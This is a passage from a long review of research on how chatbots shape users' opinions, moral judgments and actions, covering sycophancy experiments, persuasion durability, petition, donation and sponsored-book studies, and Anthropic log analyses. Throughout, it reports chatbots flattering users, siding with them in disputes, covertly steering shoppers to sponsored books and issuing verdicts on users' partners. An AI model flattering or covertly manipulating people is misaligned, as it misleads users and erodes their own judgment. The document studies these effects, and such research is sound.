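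The affirming chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning one made them less so. The study had a control group and a rating beforehand, so it is better evidence that confirmation itself has an effect than the quarrel experiments are. However, Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models had no effect on these attitudes without instructions to flatter.

Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated two parts of flattery by having some chatbots supply facts and others only approve or object. The one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, while the approval made the conversation more enjoyable. So a flattering chatbot seems to change opinions as a persuasive one does, by supplying arguments, but for the side the user has chosen. People who talked to the affirming chatbot also rated themselves further above average on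 traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar change over three weeks and found at most a marginal one.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports the opposite asymmetry. In a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, researchers told GPT-4 to strengthen each person's view on a political issue such as housing or immigration, to weaken it, or to discuss something else. The weakening conversations lowered people's confidence in their view, and the strengthening ones had no detectable effect. *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, by Sevi and Mekik, appears to be a later account of the same experiment. It puts the average fall at about 4 percentage points and is more cautious about the asymmetry, saying that the model lowered confidence "more reliably" than it raised it.

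Part of the asymmetry may come from the scale, because people who discuss an issue they care about usually start out confident and have more room to fall than to rise. But the scale can't explain everything, since Rathje and colleagues found that certainty rose on issues where opinions are at least as firm. The studies also differed in the models they used, the length of the conversations, and perhaps the number of new facts each chatbot offered.

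In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw the affirming chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in September 2026 that people discount an AI that disagrees with them. They can still be persuaded by it, since they may have no answer to its argument. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about bias, for instance, weakened the effect of ChatGPT's corrections but did not eliminate it. If people can choose which chatbot to use, one that disagrees may therefore have more to teach each user but reach fewer people.

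The effect of agreement also depends on which party the chatbot claims to support. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The chatbot claimed to support either the person's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the person. The researchers measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other, a gap that averaged 47.5 points before the conversation.

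Compared with an agreeing ally, a supposed opponent who agreed narrowed the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties by 5.3 points, mostly because people felt warmer towards the other party. A disagreeing ally narrowed it by 3.1 points, mostly because people cooled towards their own. An agreeing opponent also made people think the other party was about 11 points closer to their own position. Almost all of these differences had disappeared a month later.

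Participants' own positions did not detectably change. The agreeing ally, the closest thing in this experiment to ordinary flattery, left people no more extreme than the disagreeing ally did. This is only weak evidence that confirmation has no effect, because participants were rating their agreement with a summary of their own opinion, and most of them probably started near the top of the scale.

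### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test of whether flattery polarizes people. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30 that economists commonly use, many with real money at stake. In one, participants decided how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Others involved investing, forecasting, paying into a common pot, or weighing higher incomes against inflation. Participants read each task and said which way they were leaning. They then decided immediately, first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, or first talked to a version that the researchers had told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

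About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. Yet conversations with it brought the two sides' decisions closer together. Without a chatbot, their choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and a conversation reduced that difference by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. The estimated reduction falls to 0.13 when the researchers adjust for three yes/no tasks, in which people can hardly move except towards the other side. The pattern was about the same in moral and non-moral tasks.

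The chatbot told to flatter users raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and people who used it ended up about as far apart as people who used no chatbot. Flattery therefore pushed people apart compared with the ordinary chatbot, but only enough to cancel the effect of what they learned. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the result better than agreement or compliments did, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the conversations to push people apart.

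Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot brought people's views closer together because even a biased adviser mentions some points they have overlooked. Someone who leans towards sharing most of the $3 has probably thought less about the reasons not to, so the few opposing points influence them more. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. People also felt more certain of their final choice, and the more flattering version raised their certainty further. A rise in certainty alone is therefore poor evidence of harm, since good advice produces it too.

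The chatbot in the $3 task had all the relevant information from the opening message, including the chance that the money would get lost. When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot has only what that user chose to tell it. It can still suggest how the sister might have felt, but it can't supply the facts that the user left out. This difference could explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's result is much more reassuring than Cheng and colleagues', though the choice of comparison group could also explain it. An experiment could test these two explanations by having people discuss a real quarrel with an ordinary chatbot, a flattering one or none at all.

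### Whether people want flattery

If people prefer flattering chatbots, companies have a reason to build them. In live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the approving model's replies about 9% higher in quality than the disapproving one's and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Some called the approving model "objective" or "fair". Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly chose it because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to, and did not rate its advice as more useful.

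Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this preference. Their participants rated the more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The ordinary chatbot already flattered them, so the findings are compatible if people like a chatbot that mostly takes their side but not one that never objects. Existing products may already be close to the level of flattery that users like best. When Conlon and Schwardmann gave the opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, the average model was about as flattering as their ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more flattering than older ones.

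## Whether the changes last and whether people act on them

Most experiments on chatbots and opinion end a few minutes after the conversation, so they may not show whether a change in view lasts or affects what people do. To find out, some researchers have surveyed the same people again weeks or months later. Others have given participants the chance to take a real action, such as signing a petition or donating money.

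### Asking the same people again

Retention is the share of an immediate effect that remains at a later survey. If a conversation shifts people's opinions by 10 points relative to the control group, and the difference is 4 points a month later, retention is 40%.

In the first of their British experiments, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of the persuasive effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month for one set of ten issues, and 42% for a broader set. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary, reports that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues also remained after a month, and treats this as evidence that the initial shifts were not too volatile to matter. But two-thirds of the effect had disappeared with about a month of the campaign left. Likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards Harris,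 so about 1.3 points would have remained, roughly the shift that Coppock and colleagues measured minutes after people saw an ordinary campaign advert.

Changes in warmth towards the other party seem to fade faster than changes in opinions on policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 1,104 Democrats talked either to a chatbot that played a typical Republican or to one that discussed cats and dogs. Those who talked to the "Republican" rated real Republicans more warmly straight afterwards (d = 0.46), but a week later the difference was 0.05, which could be chance. Pooling the data with those from an earlier experiment left a small effect of 0.12 after a week, mostly among the most extreme partisans. The changes in party warmth that Kim and colleagues produced had also almost disappeared within a month.

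A thesis from the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), followed people for 18 weeks after a GPT-3.5 chatbot argued with them about free trade or a legal market in kidneys. The chatbot used utilitarian arguments, arguments from duty, emotional appeals or stories. All four changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes were still present after a week. At seven weeks only the stories still had a detectable effect, but at 18 weeks the four types combined showed a detectable change.

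This is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longest. One group's effect can be statistically significant while another's just misses significance, even if the two hardly differ, and the thesis found no sign that the type of argument affected persuasiveness overall. The later result for all four groups together suggests that the other three arguments had not stopped working, since pooling makes small effects easier to detect. The thesis also reports that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more, but that remembering the argument accurately made no difference. Perhaps people keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, or perhaps those who enjoyed the conversation both remembered it better and were easier to persuade.

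| Study | What the conversation changed | Delay | Share surveyed again | Effect right after | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 84% | d = 0.46 | d = 0.05 (could be chance) | about 11% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Views on British policies | 1 month | – | about 10 points | about 4 points | 36–42% |
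| Lin and colleagues | Likely Trump voters' support for Harris | 1 month | – | 3.9 points | about 1.3 points | about a third |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | 86% | 16.8 points | no detectable fall | nearly all |
| *Durable attitude change using active processing* | Views on kidney markets and free trade | 18 weeks | – | detectable | detectable, all arguments pooled | – |
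| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI persuaders | Views on ten British policies | 5–10 months | 69% | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, human persuaders | Views on ten British policies | 5–10 months | 69% | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be chance) | 5% |

In the British experiments, most of the shift in political opinions seems to disappear within weeks, while a small remainder fades slowly. About 40% of the shift was left after one month in one experiment, and 14% was left in another when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up, typically ten months later. If the shift had kept shrinking by the same proportion every month, almost nothing would have been left by then. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different models, issues and participants.

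Changes in conspiracy beliefs are the exception, and nobody has shown why they last. One possibility is that people hear new arguments about taxes or immigration every week, from both sides, whereas someone who has learned why the flag on the moon seemed to wave may never hear a reply. If so, doubts about a theory that is still in the news, such as fraud in the 2020 election, should fade faster than doubts about the Kennedy assassination. Changes in moral judgment also lasted two weeks in the experiment by Teng and colleagues, which had the problems of method described earlier. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* found that the shift towards judging by duties had partly worn off after two weeks, while the shift towards judging by results had not detectably changed. Two weeks is a short test, though, since the political shifts shrank by more than half in a month.

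### Ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and expert human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited everyone who had talked with a persuader to a new survey. Of the 4,055 people from the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

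The AI's effect showed no sign of fading faster than the humans', although the researchers had reason to expect that it would. Psychologists have found that changes of mind last longer when people have thought an argument through, and an AI that sends 300 words in under a second leaves little time for thinking up objections. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the AI's effect lasted better. The plausible ranges are 3% to 26% for the AI and 0% to 26% for the humans.

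Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up. This matters more than usual because the low end of the range for the AI's effect is so close to zero that a slightly different analysis could have failed to detect the effect. They did limit their choices by reusing the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments with the new answers. Nearly a third of participants did not come back, though the return rate was about the same for those who had talked to an AI and to a human.

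The researchers also use the result to argue against demand effects. Someone who moved a slider to please them in the autumn of 2025 had little reason to do so again the next September, and may not have remembered which side the chatbot took, so an effect that survives for months is hard to explain as politeness. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 that disappeared. Those may have been real changes of mind that wore off or answers that were never sincere, and a survey ten months later can't distinguish the two. Politeness would also fit a quick early loss followed by a slow one.

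A survey the next day could help to show whether an effect faded because people forgot what they had learned or because they had only been obliging the researchers. Overnight, people would forget some of what they had learned but lose most of their reason to oblige the researchers. The survey would be especially useful if it looked unrelated to the experiment, as the questionnaires in Broockman and Kalla's doorstep study did. That study still found an effect after three months, so human persuasion doesn't always fade as it did in the text chats.

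### Signing a real petition

Moving a slider on a survey takes almost no effort, so several teams have measured what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, using organisations' real petitions. The petitions' topics included nuclear weapons, child poverty, facial recognition and the suffering of mother pigs.

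Participants first rated how much they supported one of the petitions and the organisation behind it. Most then talked to a chatbot instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics. After about seven minutes, everyone could sign by going to a separate website, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation and pressing a button. The researchers counted only people who finished every step.

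The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, two new petitions and instructions designed to get people to act. The models or the petitions must have contributed to the larger effect, because a prompt to supply facts about the issue raised signing by about 12 points in 2025 and about 16 in 2026.

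The 2025 experiment also measured other actions. Participants had a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of it. They were also 11.3 points more likely to let the organisation keep money they had raised for it rather than switch the money to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In a third task, participants could earn money for the cause by clicking up to 100 times. The chatbot group made 2.3 more clicks than the control group, but the difference was not reliable when the child poverty petition was excluded.

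Demand effects are less of a worry here than with a slider, because participants had to give a name and an email address to sign the petition. Some risk remains because they were in a paid study. The control group heard no case for the petition, so some of the 12.8 points may be what any clear request would have achieved. The experiments had no group that received such a request from a leaflet or a person.

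### Changing minds and getting people to act

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. In the 2025 experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the 2026 experiment, it was 0.18.

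These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 15 data points for the 2025 figure and 8 for the 2026 one. The plausible range is about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Both figures compare chatbots rather than people, so they don't show whether a person whose opinion has changed is more likely to sign.

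The prompts provide better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. In 2025 the prompt to supply facts about the issue moved support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it was no better at getting people to sign. In 2026 it was the most effective of the eight strategies at changing opinions and the least effective at getting signatures. People who said they had learned a lot from a version of the chatbot had also changed their opinions more, but they were no more likely to have signed.

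The other strategies included helping people plan when and how to act, leading them from small commitments to larger ones, and having them imagine regretting doing nothing. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies collected the most signatures. The chatbots randomly assigned to press for action changed opinions less than the one that supplied facts. This supports the suspicion that Chen and colleagues' chatbots were suggesting petitions to people who had already begun to agree.

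Information seems to have done little to increase signatures because opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. The researchers checked that the smaller opinion change among supporters was not just because they were already near the top of the scale. Political scientists similarly distinguish persuading opponents from mobilising supporters.

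People's opinions and actions can change separately, as with the woman who has views on farrowing crates. If someone sends her the petition about mother pigs, she may agree with all of it and still not sign. A chatbot that says the form takes a minute and asks whether she could do it now may get her signature without changing any belief, attitude or value. Her neighbour with the sows might hear the facts, think somewhat better of a ban and still not sign. The woman's signature would therefore be evidence that the conversation affected her, but not that it changed her mind, and a survey of her opinions would miss the effect.

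### Money given, and money kept

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations in the fourth experiment of their contest. Participants talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with an AI that discussed something unrelated, or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed Claude to explain with concrete facts what a single donation achieves. After the conversation, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

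People who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Claude's audience was also 6 percentage points more likely to give something, and those who gave donated larger amounts. As in the contest over opinions, the canvassers had to type, which is not how they usually raise money.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. Claude's audience gave 1.4 pence more than the canvassers' audience, with a plausible range from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more.

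Fading effects matter less to a charity than to a political campaign. The charity keeps the money people gave on the first day, and a signature stays on a petition after the signer loses interest, but a campaign needs a changed opinion to last until the vote. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured another action that people take right away. After five minutes with a chatbot that played a member of the other party, 67% of people chose to talk for three minutes with a real member of that party rather than spend three minutes thinking about their own death, compared with 61% in the control group. Participants had to do what they chose. In another of the team's experiments, the warmth produced by such chats had mostly gone after a week, so the offer might not have worked as well a week later. By then, though, some people would already have had the real conversation.

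Claude had instructions to raise money, and an adviser without such instructions may have no effect on giving, even if people find it convincing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered people into a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Those who first talked to ChatGPT-5.5 would give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another participant and £30.40 for those who decided alone. None of the differences was statistically significant. Participants found ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than the human advice (d = 0.91).

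With about 140 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that advice has no effect. ChatGPT probably did not raise donations by more than about £1, but it could have lowered them by £10. A drop of that size would matter to anyone worried about flattery, since a chatbot that approves of keeping the money makes it easier to keep. ChatGPT went along with people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When asked to make the decision itself, with no user involved, the model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it named an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It seems to have adjusted its advice to the person it was talking to.

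*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 people. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but their well-being was no better for it. The 75% may not be evidence of strong influence. If a chatbot mostly recommends what people were already inclined to do, most of them will follow its advice and few will have changed course. The figure is also self-reported, and it doesn't show what people would have done without the conversation.

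### Choosing a sponsored book

Shopping experiments can measure steering more exactly than political ones because researchers can randomly choose which product to promote. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book to receive from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Those books were no better than the rest on average, so people choosing freely should have picked one about 20% of the time.

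One group used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. The others used a chatbot built on one of five leading models. For some of them, the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions. For the rest, it was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, either with no further conditions, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, or with orders to hide what it was doing. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The last column of the table gives the average share of correct answers, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

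| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

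What the chatbot said had a much larger effect than position on the page, which made little difference. The five models did not differ reliably. The 61% figure probably overstates how far a chatbot can change what people want, because most participants did not care much which book they got. About two-thirds took $1 when the researchers offered it in place of the book.

The share who kept the book was about the same in every group, between 30% and 39%. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people were really convinced, since those whom the chatbot had merely pushed into a choice should have been quicker to give it up. It could equally mean that people in every group cared little about the choice. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had talked to a persuading chatbot,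 and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. So roughly one in seven of the people who had kept a book on a chatbot's recommendation gave it up after the disclosure.

The warning and the labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. In the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, showing people a political chatbot's instructions halved its effect. The results may differ because the stakes do. Someone who learns that a thriller is sponsored may still want to read it, but someone who learns that a campaign told a chatbot to change her mind has a reason to resist. Instructing the bookselling chatbot to hide its aim made it harder to detect but cut its success rate by about a third. People still chose sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance.

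## What records and surveys of real use show

Usage records and surveys can show how often people encounter a model's views in ordinary life, and on what topics. Experiments can't, because researchers choose the topics and recruit the participants. A few researchers have also searched real conversations for signs that a chatbot influenced someone.

### How many people ask for advice

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026), up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. The fullest account of what these people do is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT. Non-work messages had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all messages. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using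 ChatGPT*, gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations and reports that in 49% of messages people were asking for information or advice, rather than getting a task done or expressing themselves.

The topic figures don't show how many conversations touch on politics or right and wrong. United Nations University reports that "practical guidance" made up around 29% of use and "seeking information" 24%, up from 14%. However, the first category includes workout plans and school tutoring, and the second combines current events with recipes.

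A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In 6% of those, people asked what they should do, as in "Should I take this job?" Health accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%. Requests for relationship advice therefore made up about 0.7% of the filtered conversations.

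Surveys give much higher figures. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The 68% and the 6% can both be right because the 68% is a share of people and the 6% is a share of conversations. If each conversation had a 6% chance of being a request for guidance, someone who had 20 conversations would have a 71% chance of having asked at least once.

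The wording of the question matters too. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, described in *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026), 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, but only 10% used them for "emotional support or advice". Among adults under 30, the figure was 20%. Age explains some of the gap from Gallup's 68%, and wording probably explains some too, because a person who asked a chatbot which course to take at college would say yes to "advice" but no to "emotional support or advice".

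Heavy use is also less common than the totals suggest. Only 20% of the young people Gallup surveyed in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half of those in the first three countries had used it no more than a few times in the past month. If small shifts in opinion add up through repeated use, they would add up more for frequent users than for occasional ones.

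The samples of conversations differ as much as the surveys do. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and found that practical guidance made up 14.7% of them, about half the global figure. This may reflect who ends up in WildChat more than how Australians use ChatGPT, since the collection leans towards casual and creative use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, uses 202,590 conversations that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were paid to donate. Two-thirds of the donors were men, and all did paid micro-work online.

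### Looking for influence in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting what people believe, judge or do. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. For example, someone who cares about a local forest might come away from a chat thinking that economic needs should come before protecting it.

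A transcript rarely shows what someone's values were beforehand, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to distortion. For value judgments, that means the user hands moral questions over to the AI. They rated the potential for distortion as moderate if the user regularly asked for verdicts such as "tell me if I'm a good person", and severe if the user did this systematically ("I only trust your ethical guidance").

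The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations to which the question was barely relevant, such as coding help, and those where the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Researchers read only summaries of groups of similar conversations, not the conversations themselves.

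| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

For value judgments, the three levels add up to about one conversation in 50. The rates vary widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about society and culture. (A chart published by Anthropic puts the figure for relationships and lifestyle at about 9.5%.) The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. An average over all conversations therefore understates the problem for people who discuss their private lives with the chatbot.

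These figures are rough. When the researchers compared the ratings with human ones, more than 95% fell within one level. That is easy to achieve on a four-level scale, where a classifier that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

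In the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments, Claude most often judged someone's character, such as by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also told users what to do, for example to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong", and seldom disputed them. This pattern tended to hold throughout a conversation, whereas false beliefs typically grew more elaborate as users built on each confirmation.

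In the logs, people asked for a judgment and got one, whereas in the persuasion experiments a chatbot tried to persuade people who had not asked for its opinion. The logged exchanges are much closer to the moral advice experiments, where recommendations changed people's judgments even without reasons. The logs show that people make such requests outside the laboratory, but not whether the answers changed their judgments.

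### What "none found" means

The researchers also looked for evidence that distortion had already occurred. For beliefs, the evidence was statements like "you've opened my eyes", sometimes followed by steps such as ending a relationship. For actions, it was often regret, as when people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me".

They found no such case for value judgments in the December sample. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method could only detect a distorted value judgment if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister asks Claude who was right, and adopts its view of what sisters owe each other. She will express no regret if she is happy with that view, and if she regrets it a year later, she probably won't tell Claude. The method therefore misses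 the changes that matter most for lasting values, in which someone comes to hold a new standard and regards it as her own.

It is also unclear whether such a change would be a distortion. People revise their values after talking to friends, priests and teachers, and sometimes they are right to. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not bad in itself, and ask whether the resulting judgment fits the person's own values. They couldn't determine this from transcripts, so they measured the potential for distortion.

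### How people rated these conversations

Claude users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgments or actions.

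People rated their conversations below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. This is partly true by definition, because regret was one of the signs. People who had adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, since they thought the belief was true.

This agrees with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred the chatbot that approved of their conduct. But the people who rate replies are a small, self-selected group, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Companies use ratings like these to train models, so the researchers also tested a preference model, the program that scores candidate replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts to invite overbearing answers and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies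 to each. The share of overbearing replies changed little, so Anthropic's training seemed neither to cause nor to correct the problem.

Moderate and severe cases became more common among the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rates also rose within personal subjects, so a shift towards those subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it unfolded over months. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or better models may have given people fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, making emotional conversations a larger share of those they rated. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

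Anthropic's later study of personal guidance, again with Claude as the judge, found flattery in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. When users pushed back against Claude's view, the rate was 18%, twice as high as when they didn't. People were also most likely to push back on relationship advice. So the users who most resist an unwelcome answer may be the most likely to end up with a flattering one. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented conversations of this type. In a deliberately hard test, it flattered users in relationship conversations about half as often as the previous model did, so rates from any one month can quickly go out of date.

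### Who can check the logs

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that study their own products. Anthropic (2026) writes that a handful of laboratories hold the data on real use, and describes a trial in which three outside groups each designed their own study of about 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic kept the right to review the results for accuracy, privacy and confidential information, but had no other say in the findings.

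The Stanford group's results balance the accounts of people sending Claude's messages word for word. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote. Yet in more than half of conversations, they handed over tasks with real consequences, most often when they wanted professional guidance on matters such as law or money. The two studies addressed different questions, and people may well edit a business plan more carefully than a text to an ex-partner.

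The outside researchers couldn't read the conversations either. They wrote questions that Claude answered for every conversation, and they saw only the totals. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category without anyone noticing. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude data. The same weakness probably affects Anthropic's studies, although its staff could refine their questions over weeks.

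### Signs outside the chat window

If chatbots change how people think, the change might show up in what people write and say elsewhere. The clearest sign so far is in vocabulary. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", became much more common in scientific abstracts after its release, but this shows only that scientists used it to write. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that such words also became more common in academic talks on YouTube. This is better evidence that people had absorbed the words, although some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had edited. Neither finding shows that people's opinions changed.

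On X, people try to settle public arguments by tagging Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and asking whether the post is true. This shows that some people use a model to judge disputes, but not that the person it contradicts accepts its answer. People also have more reason to tag Grok when they expect it to agree with them.

### Why logs can't show who influenced whom

People choose whether to use a chatbot, what to ask and when to stop, and in any log these choices can look like the chatbot's influence. A Gallup survey found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but it couldn't show whether AI made them lonely, whether lonely people turned to AI, or whether something else explained both. If regular chatbot users turned out to be more liberal than other people, the same three explanations would be possible.

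Following a conversation from start to finish doesn't solve the problem, because users who disagree with the chatbot may leave early. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether their partner is manipulative. Sixty already think so and 40 don't, and the chatbot tells all of them yes. Nobody changes their mind, but 20 of the doubters are annoyed and close the window. Of the 80 people still talking, 60 believe the partner is manipulative, so agreement seems to have risen from 60% to 75%.

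Chatbots also respond to what users tell them, so a user and a model may end up sounding alike because the model followed the user. The keystroke records from the writing experiments had the same problem, but random assignment gave the researchers a comparison that didn't depend on the writer's choices. Logs of real use have no such comparison. Anthropic says the transcripts in its guidance study can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In that study, 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, but others may have done so without mentioning it.

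### Following people for longer

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers should stop judging models by single conversations and track what happens to the people who use them. They compare three methods. Controlled trials can show cause, but they usually last only weeks, participants drop out, and people who know they are being recorded may behave differently. Logs record natural behaviour but don't show cause, and companies own most of them. Simulated users are cheap and safe, but they become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal a risk that is missing from the model's training data.

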